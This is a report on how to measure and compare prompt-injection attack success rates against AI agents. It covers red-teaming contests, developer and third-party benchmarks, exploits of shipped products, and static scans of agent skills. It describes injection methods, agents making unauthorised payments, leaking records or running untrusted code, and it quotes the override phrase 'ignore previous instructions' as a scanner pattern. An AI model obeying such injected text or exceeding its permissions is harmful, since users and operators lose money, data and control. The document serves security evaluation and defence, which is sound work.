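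Predicting a large attack from a small test is therefore risky. Feng and colleagues took 100 attempts per request, put each request's observed rate into the formula above, and predicted success within 1,000 attempts. These predictions were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, while a prediction from the fitted curve was wrong by only 1.7 points. The formula counts a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, but if its true chance is one in 500, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed.

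In their simulations with 10,000 total attempts, making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave the most stable estimate of how quickly risk grows. The shop cannot write 1,000 scenarios, but it would probably learn more from running 40 scenarios ten times each than from running four scenarios 100 times each.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose 50 independent attempts produce no breaks. The agent's true rate could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, the tester works out which rate would give 50 clean attempts only 5% of the time:

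(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation of the bound. The last column of the table applies the bound to a customer with ten conversations.

| Independent attempts with no breaks | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
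| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% |

Fifty clean attempts therefore don't rule out that a customer with ten conversations would succeed nearly half the time.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried, in the proportions tried. When NIST's AI centre tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model resisted attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor had. Its measured attack success rate rose sharply under attacks developed for it. More runs of the old attacks would have tightened the bound without revealing this weakness.

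A result with some breaks needs a range too. Eight breaks in 100 independent attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. If another agent breaks its rules in 14 of 100 attempts, the shop can't yet tell which agent is safer.

### Attempts that are not independent

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but attempts on the same scenario, or by the same attacker with the same template, often succeed or fail together. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about as narrow as it would be if all attempts were independent. But a few experts produced a large share of the successes, and four people wrote all the attacks in four of the five largest groups of near-identical successes. With other participants, the rate could differ by much more than the interval suggests.

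One remedy is to resample whole scenarios instead of single attempts. Suppose a tester runs each scenario 100 times on the agent with two weak scenarios in 20, and finds 60 breaks in 2,000 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%. To resample by scenario, the tester draws 20 scenarios at random from the 20, allowing repeats, calculates the rate, and does this thousands of times. Some draws contain neither weak scenario and others contain one of them several times, so the interval widens to 0% to 7.5%. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within set limits while pursuing a goal, also resamples by task.

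For the same reason, 50 clean runs from ten scenarios, each run five times, may provide little more evidence than ten observations. If each scenario either always makes the agent break its rules or never does, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that do is 26%.

Repeated runs are still necessary because an agent can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although attacks on the Claude and GPT families still worked at least half the time. A single run can't distinguish an attack that works once in ten tries from one that always works. But if the text is fixed and the agent's response never varies, ten runs provide no more information than one, and the formula for success within k attempts no longer describes an attacker's chances.

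The formula also fails when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. Most of SkillAttack's successes first came in its third or fourth round, so its first-round rate would have predicted its overall success poorly. For an adaptive attack, the tester should count a whole search with a fixed budget as one attempt, repeat the search from the start, and report the measured success rate at several budgets.

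### Correcting for the judge's errors

The runs a judge flags include real breaks and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real breaks the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other runs it clears. Therefore:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

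true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of the refund agent's runs, catches 90% of breaks and clears 96% of non-breaks. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.86, or about 4.7%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 42 of the 47 real breaks and 38 of the 953 other runs. Nearly half of its flags would be false, even though it classifies most runs correctly.

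The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. At 92% the estimate falls to zero, and below that it becomes negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, three of the four corrected rates were negative on one dataset that had only three labels for estimating specificity. If the shop's 96% comes from 50 hand-checked runs, of which the judge cleared 48, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%, and the corrected break rate anywhere from zero to almost 8%.

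The interval around the corrected rate has to include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used a procedure that the shop could adapt as follows:

1. Draw scenarios at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the flagged rate.
2. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity that reflect how many hand-checked runs each estimate rests on.
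3. Apply the correction.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

No correction works for a judge that guesses at random, because its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes this case from its derivation, but it can happen in practice. In the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip on chat responses produced under attack. Zhang and colleagues also point out that when a judge flags no failures, the reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

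Fewer verdicts need correcting when a program can decide some of them. *ScopeBench* first counts the violations a program can verify, then applies the correction only to the runs the judge reviewed. If the shop's ledger shows violations in 5% of runs, and the judge above flags 8% of the rest for forbidden promises, the correction lowers that 8% to 4.7%. The total is then 5% + 95% × 4.7%, or about 9.4%, compared with 12.6% without the correction. *ScopeBench* publishes the uncorrected figures as its main result and the corrected ones as a check, which seems wise when the judge's accuracy is uncertain.

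False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an agent never breaks a rule, but the judge has an independent 4% chance of wrongly flagging each run. After ten attempts per scenario, 34% of scenarios would appear to have a break, and after 100 attempts, 98% would. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judge errors explain some of the reported gains from attacks that rely on many attempts. Before reporting that the agent broke a rule in a scenario, the tester should confirm at least one of the flagged breaks against the ledger or by hand.

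### When one break costs more than ten

The attack success rate counts all breaks equally. Suppose two agents need approval to pay more than 100 dollars. One pays 110 dollars without approval in 10% of attempts, and the other pays 4,000 dollars without approval in 1%. The first has ten times the attack success rate, but it exceeds the limit by 10 dollars each time, or an average of one dollar per attempt. The second exceeds it by 3,900 dollars, or an average of 39 dollars per attempt.

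The general formula multiplies the rate of each kind of break by its cost and adds the results:

expected harm per attempt = sum of (rate of each kind of break × its cost)

This works well for refunds, but a leaked address is harder to price, and a tester can change the ranking of two agents by choosing different weights. If the shop gives its rules severity weights, as PROBE does, it should set them before the test and publish the unweighted rate for each rule alongside the total. It should also report the worst single outcome, because even a weighted average can make a rare 4,000-dollar payment look small.

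### When two rates can be compared

Attack success rates are useful for comparing two agents only if the rest of the test was the same. The rules and success conditions, the attacker, the number of attempts, the judge and the agent framework must all match, unless one of them is what the tester wants to compare. More generally, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and that each must measure its quantity accurately. They found that published jailbreak studies often fail to meet one or both conditions.

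Their main example is a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one against Llama 2 13B. For each request, the new attack sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings and submitted the most promising of the 392 for judging. The established attack got one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the new attack is better.

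Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with 49 responses under every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the responses became more random. In another test, they sent Llama 2 7B each harmful request 50 times, unchanged, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable either. Still, anyone who presents an attack that needs 50 attempts should show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

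Success conditions can differ in less obvious ways. In the Arena, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and also keep the agent's reply from revealing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the condition on the reply. A shop that loses 450 dollars loses it whether or not the agent mentions the payment, so the 16% figure is more relevant to the shop. Nasr and colleagues required human attackers to leave the user's own task completed as well, while their automated search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. This difference somewhat understates the lead they found for people over the search.

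A success rate may not measure how often an agent breaks a rule, because some test requests can be answered without breaking it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's policy on political activities. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request, arguably for seven, and not at all for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model breaks the policy. Rates for different rules are also hard to compare. If the refund agent breaks the refund limit more often than the data rule, the refund scenarios may have been easier to attack.

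Using the same judge for both systems is necessary, but it may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's runs correctly. If the judge flags 76% of real failures and 16% of other runs on the first system, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The systems look different only because the judge errs differently on them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes such as the style of a model's output raised the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Two agents that write differently could therefore get different scores for the same behaviour.

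Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two widely used judges across ten attacks and 25 models and also found discrepancies large enough to change rankings.

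The measured success rate also depends on how many verdicts each success requires. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges assess jailbreaks up to ten times. Requiring all ten verdicts to agree, rather than accepting one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. They call comparisons that mix the two standards invalid, although the attacks ranked in the same order under both. The drop came entirely from randomness in the judge and disappeared when they set the judge to answer consistently. Their evaluation set had only ten requests. The stricter standard also isn't necessarily more accurate, because a judge that independently catches 90% of real breaks each time would confirm one ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

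Even an identical test can become unfair once developers have trained an agent on its attacks. To compare two versions of the refund agent, the shop should run both on the same scenarios, including some that neither version's developers have seen, and check which results changed. Knowing that the new version stopped breaking its rules in four scenarios and started breaking them in another is more informative than knowing that the average fell.

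Each test report should give enough detail for others to judge whether a comparison is fair. For the refund agent, it might read, "six breaks in 200 attempts, in two of 20 scenarios; ten separate conversations per scenario; attacker had read the public refund terms; breaks confirmed in the ledger". The software versions from the log should be listed beside this summary.

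## What tests of current agents have found

Agents have become much harder to attack, but estimates of the remaining risk depend heavily on who tests them and how. In spring 2025, attackers could make every leading agent break almost any of its rules. By September 2026, OpenAI's best model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark run by the security company PromptArmor, attacks succeeded against the same model in 7.6% of test cases.

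### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, whose American counterpart joined as a co-judge in the last week (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and roughly 62,000 succeeded. One attacker got a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records, and others got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that the user was 14.

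The table uses data from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and gives successful attacks as a share of user sessions. A session could include several attempts, so these rates are higher than the per-attempt rate of about 3%.

| Kind of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect injections | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Unauthorised objectives | 7.0% | none | 7.0% |
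| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect injections succeeded nearly five times as often as direct attacks, and nearly nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. Participants chose what to attack and how, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, in 2025 an attacker who could write in the refund agent's order notes would probably have had a much better chance than one who could only use the chat.

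The organisers then built a benchmark called ART from the successful attacks. For each combination of model and scenario, they took up to five attacks that had passed a stricter judge. This produced 4,700 attacks, about 107 per scenario, which they ran on 19 models. A single attack caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the share approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the contest.

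The figure of nearly 100% is a share of scenarios, not of attacks, and every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. So nearly every agent had a weakness in nearly every scenario, and an attacker with a set of effective attacks could find it within a few tries.

Attacks also transferred between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An operator who replaces a vulnerable model with another from the same developer may therefore keep much of the vulnerability. One attack template, which needed only the harmful task filled in, caused violations with a single message in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

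More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but the correlation was too weak to help in choosing a model. o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

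Developers have since replaced all of these models, and ART attacks no longer succeed against every agent. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises part of the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Gray Swan ran ART attacks in 19 scenarios, and a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. Anthropic reports that its next model in this line, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Gray Swan had planned to update ART from later contests, so the 2026 test may differ from the 2025 one, but the drop from near-certain to near-zero failure is too large to dismiss.

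### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan first held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025, with 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues name the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners in designing the scenarios. Dziemian (2026), in the company post *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, adds CAISI, NIST's AI centre, to the list. CAISI describes a narrower role in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, saying that it contributed to the method of analysis and would receive data from the contest. It reports more than 250,000 attempts.

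Each scenario started in the middle of a conversation. The agent was using business or household tools in 18 scenarios, working on code in 15, and operating a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks in 8. The participant filled in one passage of an email, a file or a web page. The agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could call several tools. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, to make the comparison fairer to models without a reasoning mode.

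Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded at least once in every scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded at least once in about a third of scenarios. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts with tools, 3.13% with computer use and 2.51% with code. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they used real coding transcripts, which resemble the material in safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were well above the averages, at 16.2% with computer use and 8.9% with tools.

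For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of attacks that worked, although they often reused a good template.

As in the earlier contest, a model's capability did not reliably predict its robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on a test of scientific knowledge, which was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to reach significance, so a real but moderate relation could easily have gone undetected. Within the Claude family, the more capable models failed less often, with Opus 4.5 failing in 0.5% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 in 1.3%. This pattern did not hold across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same knowledge score,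 but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. Training against attacks probably affects robustness more than general ability does.

After the contest, the organisers tried the collected attacks on models that had not taken part. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed against 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These 13 models are now old too, but the contest continues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan competition that pays for injections against agent frameworks that customers use.

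### What developers report about their newest models

OpenAI attacks its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained by self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI updated in August 2026. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time and its direct attacks about 0.05% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports 99.79% robustness against indirect attacks and 99.99% against direct ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time, about one eighteenth as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol.

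These figures are averages per query in OpenAI's own test environments, not estimates of how often real deployments fail. OpenAI also trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker, so its training had prepared it for this sort of test. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker whose outputs it had kept out of training. Doing the same for injections would show how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

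OpenAI's test measures only whether a user can override instructions from the operator or developer. A refund shop customer who falsely claims that a manager approved a 450-dollar refund is pretending to meet the exception to the limit, not asking the agent to ignore the limit. A model could score 99.99% on the test and still accept the false claim.

GPT-6 Sol, a sister model of Astra, apparently did not improve as much. OpenAI published its results on 7 October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, but takes the second figure from a blog's reading of OpenAI's report. If that figure is right, indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 2.87% of the time, nearly 14 times as often as against Astra. The rate was 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna, higher than the 2.94%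 that TechRepublic reports for GPT-5.6 Luna. A shop that chooses a GPT-6 model should therefore look up the results for that version. The same applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which has had its own system card since 17 November.

Anthropic breaks its results down by setting, number of attempts and whether the model runs with safeguards around it, such as filters that look for attacks. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and those for Opus 4.8 in a later article on Anthropic's browser agent. The June figures for Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that analysed the system card. The table shows these results beside OpenAI's indirect results.

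| Model | Setting | Attack success rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 200 attempts, without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | One attempt, without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 78.6% | Within 200 attempts, without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 57.1% | Within 200 attempts, with safeguards |
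| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% | Per attempt, without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 0.5% | With safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 0.41% | Adaptive attacks, up to 200 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Content from tools | 3.77% | Per query, GPT-Red's attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Content from tools | 0.21% | Per query, GPT-Red's attacks |
| GPT-6 Sol | Content from tools | 2.87% | Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests |

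Opus 4.6 can look unbreakable or highly vulnerable, depending on the row of results. In the graphical interface, its failures were concentrated in some scenarios, since more than a fifth of the cases withstood 200 attempts.

The coding results are harder to compare over time. Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in February, and Digital Applied reports 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The increase could mean that the later model is worse or that the later test used a stronger attacker. Fable 5's 0.41% comes from the same comparison as the 2.09%, so its lower rate more plausibly reflects a better model.

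Anthropic's summary of its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes vulnerability to attack as broadly comparable to that of earlier models and mentions the record result on Gray Swan's benchmark. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections. They accuse Anthropic of reporting the decline quietly under a reassuring headline, and find comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both readings can be correct, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

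All the Anthropic figures in the table are for models older than Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards have little to do with refunds, so a shop should not treat them as protection against a forged delivery note.

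### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's benchmark includes Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models. The company starts from GDPval, an existing collection of professional tasks, and inserts attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real products. In one type of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. The benchmark uses fixed checks rather than a model judge to determine whether an attack worked.

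The table shows selected results with five attempts per case, all models at medium reasoning effort, and PromptArmor's 95% intervals.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
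| Beam 1.0 | 72.9% ± 6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The differences between the top models are small compared with the uncertainty. Chance would not easily explain Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2, but the difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance. Lower in the ranking, the gaps are far too wide to be noise. Across the first 21 models that PromptArmor tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases, and the rates for Chinese models ranged from 30.5% to 51.4%. Many businesses run agents on models other than the newest American flagships, so the flagships' good results do not apply to those agents.

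Newer versions were not always safer. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in half the cases, compared with 31.4% for the earlier Kimi K3. Larger models were not always safer either. Inkling 2 Small failed in 30.0% of cases, a lower rate than most of the larger models.

PromptArmor works in AI security and vendor risk, and it advertises that the attacks in its benchmark have the highest success rates on frontier models. It has a commercial reason to show that agents are vulnerable, just as developers have a reason to show that theirs are safe. Fixed checks do confirm that the attacks succeeded. But because the attacks were collected for their strength, the results cannot show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

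### Attacks on shipped products

In July 2026, several researchers attacked products that people already used. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four pieces of research published within about ten days, on targets that ranged from a browser assistant to an agent's stored memory. In the first, Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could take control of Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant started certain built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the user had made it. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical when the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

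Even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this, because the software presented the attacker's request as the user's own. Cross describes a similar problem in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 let an injection run unauthorised code because of how the framework turned the model's output into tool calls. For the refund agent, the equivalent might be a ticket system that lets a customer set the "approved" field, so that the agent checks the ticket correctly but still pays the wrong person.

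Other attacks did depend on the model's judgement. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's coding agent in which the user asked only for a summary of a simple software repository. In some of the ten runs, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In two, it looked at the code more carefully and refused, and four runs triggered Anthropic's safety classifiers. The tester considered Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which had run the code more consistently. Ten runs of one attack are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a leading agent could fail on an ordinary request.

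A single successful attack may also spread to other agents, and a success rate per attempt does not measure that damage. Cross cites a report by the security company Adversa AI on experiments by OpenAI's red team. In simulated environments, some injections made agents pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into outgoing emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it.

### How much of the gain comes from the model

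Some of an agent's resistance to attack clearly comes from the model itself. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview. Nothing around the model affected those results, so the difference must come from the models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both faced the same set of attacks, which supports this conclusion.

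For Opus 4.8, though, safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, a much larger improvement than the one from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. Safeguards helped less when attackers had 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, lowering the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two tests used different settings and budgets, so they do not show that Anthropic's safeguards improved between February and May. A filter that stops most single attempts may still fail against a persistent attacker.

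In a test by the security vendor Reco, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 received nearly identical safety scores. Opus 4.8 usually explained why it refused. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, and called tools less often. Reco attributes Fable's score mainly to suppression rather than reasoning. The empty responses look as if a filter produced them, but the output alone isn't enough to be certain. The source of the protection matters to users. If the refund agent returned empty responses, the money would be safe, but an honest customer whose message resembled an attack might get no answer.

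An operator also needs to know which safeguards come with the model. If the shop builds its own browser-based agent on Opus 4.8 without the protections in Anthropic's test, 31.5% is a better starting estimate than 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues recommend relying on the design of the whole system, for example by limiting what the agent can do and preventing untrusted text from controlling its actions.

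Reasoning has not reliably protected agents against attack. In the Arena's rerun of successful attacks, Kimi K2 failed less often with reasoning on (30%) than with it off (35%). But in tests across 129 environments with safeguards on, Opus 4.8's browser agent had a failure rate of 0.5% with reasoning on and zero with it off. The shop should test the refund agent in the mode it will use.

### Why different testers get different figures

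GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of results differing between tests. Its attack success rate was 0.21% in OpenAI's indirect tests and 7.6% in PromptArmor's, 36 times as high. The number of attempts explains little of this difference, because five independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would succeed at least once only about 1% of the time.

The choice of attacks probably explains more. OpenAI generated its attacks with an automated system related to the one it used in training, while PromptArmor, an outside company, based its attacks on methods that had worked against real products. The tasks also differed, because PromptArmor used long professional assignments in which an agent may take many steps and read many documents before it reaches the harmful one.

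GPT-6 Astra is still evidently harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, since its rate was lower in both tests. The rate fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's tests, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but those attacks were similar to the ones used in training. In PromptArmor's tests it fell only about fourfold, from 33.3% to 7.6%. The smaller improvement is the safer guide for a shop whose attackers will not use GPT-Red.

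Developers also change their tests when models begin to pass them. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI reported robustness to known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. By September it had dropped that test because recent models scored too well for it to be informative. Replacing such tests is good practice, but it makes scores harder to compare across system cards. Consistently high scores may come from increasingly harder tests, in which case comparing them directly understates progress. Comparisons can also overstate progress, if a developer keeps using a test that its training has already covered.

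None of these figures measures a refund agent with a 100-dollar limit. The Arena's tool scenarios and the 2025 challenge's data leaks are the closest in subject, but they used older models, and the newest results mostly concern code, browsers and office work. The shop can use these figures to decide which models are worth testing. For example, PromptArmor's results give it a strong reason to try Gemini 4 Carbon before Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hardly any reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2.

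## How static scans examine an agent's instructions

Every result so far came from attacking an agent while it worked. Static scans don't run the agent, and they include two checks. A content scan looks for hostile or risky material in skills, tool descriptions and instruction files. For the refund agent, it would cover the returns skill and the description of the label-printing tool. A prompt audit looks for protective wording that is missing from the operator's own system prompt. Here it would cover the text that contains the shop's two rules.

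### Content scans, step by step

Suppose the returns skill consists of these instructions and a short script, label.py, which sends the customer's address to the company that prints the shop's labels. Both the instructions and the script are harmless.

```
description: Makes a return label for an order.
1. Save the order's delivery address in order.json.
2. Run label.py and send the customer the link it prints.
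3. Delete order.json.
```

```
key = os.environ["LABEL_KEY"]
address = open("order.json").read()
reply = requests.post(LABEL_COMPANY, data=address, headers={"key": key})
print(reply.text)
```

The simplest method, pattern matching, searches the files for fixed words and fragments of code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner whose first stage works this way. It searches scripts for commands that run downloaded code, take administrator rights or read stored passwords, and it searches instructions for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". One pattern matches any use of os.environ, which reads a setting from the computer, so the scan would flag the first line of the label script. But almost any script that uses a paid service needs a key, and many read it this way. On 200 skills that researchers had labelled by hand, the patterns alone found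 91.2% of the vulnerable skills, but only 71.4% of the skills they flagged were vulnerable.

Data-flow analysis follows what a program does with a value. The analyser marks the places where sensitive data enters the program (sources) and the places where data leaves it (sinks), then traces the paths between them. In the label script, the address goes from a file into a web request, and the key goes from the computer's settings into the same request. Pattern matching can find a key and a web request in the same script, but it can't show whether the key is part of the request.

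Even a correctly traced path may not show whether a transfer is legitimate. Wu, Li and Liu (2026) acknowledge in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* that their analysis records the types of source and sink but not the destination. It therefore can't distinguish sending the key to the label company from sending it to a thief.

Wu and colleagues use such evidence to compare what a skill declares with what it does. They list 29 capabilities, such as reading a project's files or sending a web request. If D is the set of capabilities the skill declares and A is the set found in its code and instructions, then:

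undeclared capabilities = A without D

unused declarations = D without A

The returns skill's description mentions only making a label, so writing and deleting a file, reading a key and sending a web request would probably all count as undeclared.

The third method is review by a language model, which can assess whether the skill's stated purpose explains these capabilities. *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) divides the review into four steps. The model works out the skill's purpose, lists any behaviour that goes beyond it, matches that behaviour to security principles and assigns it to a category of attack. The returns skill needs an address and a key for the label company to make a label, so the model should pass it, perhaps with a note that the description leaves out the web request. If the script sent the whole customer list instead of one address, its data flow would look much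 the same, but the model would have a reason to flag it.

The same comparison works for tool descriptions and other metadata. Wu and colleagues found a skill that was described as a messaging integration, but its metadata contained an instruction for the agent to use it for every question a user asked, which messaging doesn't explain.

A model can also rate harmful code as safe because the skill has a plausible purpose. Wu and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations that declared only file access, although one line of its code gave an outside computer control of the user's machine. Two models rated the skill safe, one on the grounds that the suspicious code was necessary for the skill's core function. The code analysis had found the undeclared capability, and a fixed rule overrode the models' verdict.

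Many scanners therefore combine methods. Liu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review every skill flagged by their patterns or by a set of ready-made text filters. Of the 200 labelled skills, the full scanner flagged 60, of which 52 were vulnerable, and missed 11 other vulnerable skills. Four of the eight false alarms were legitimate security tools.

### What content scans find at scale

Liu and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills they collected from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills and patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent in 5.2%. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of being vulnerable as skills without them.

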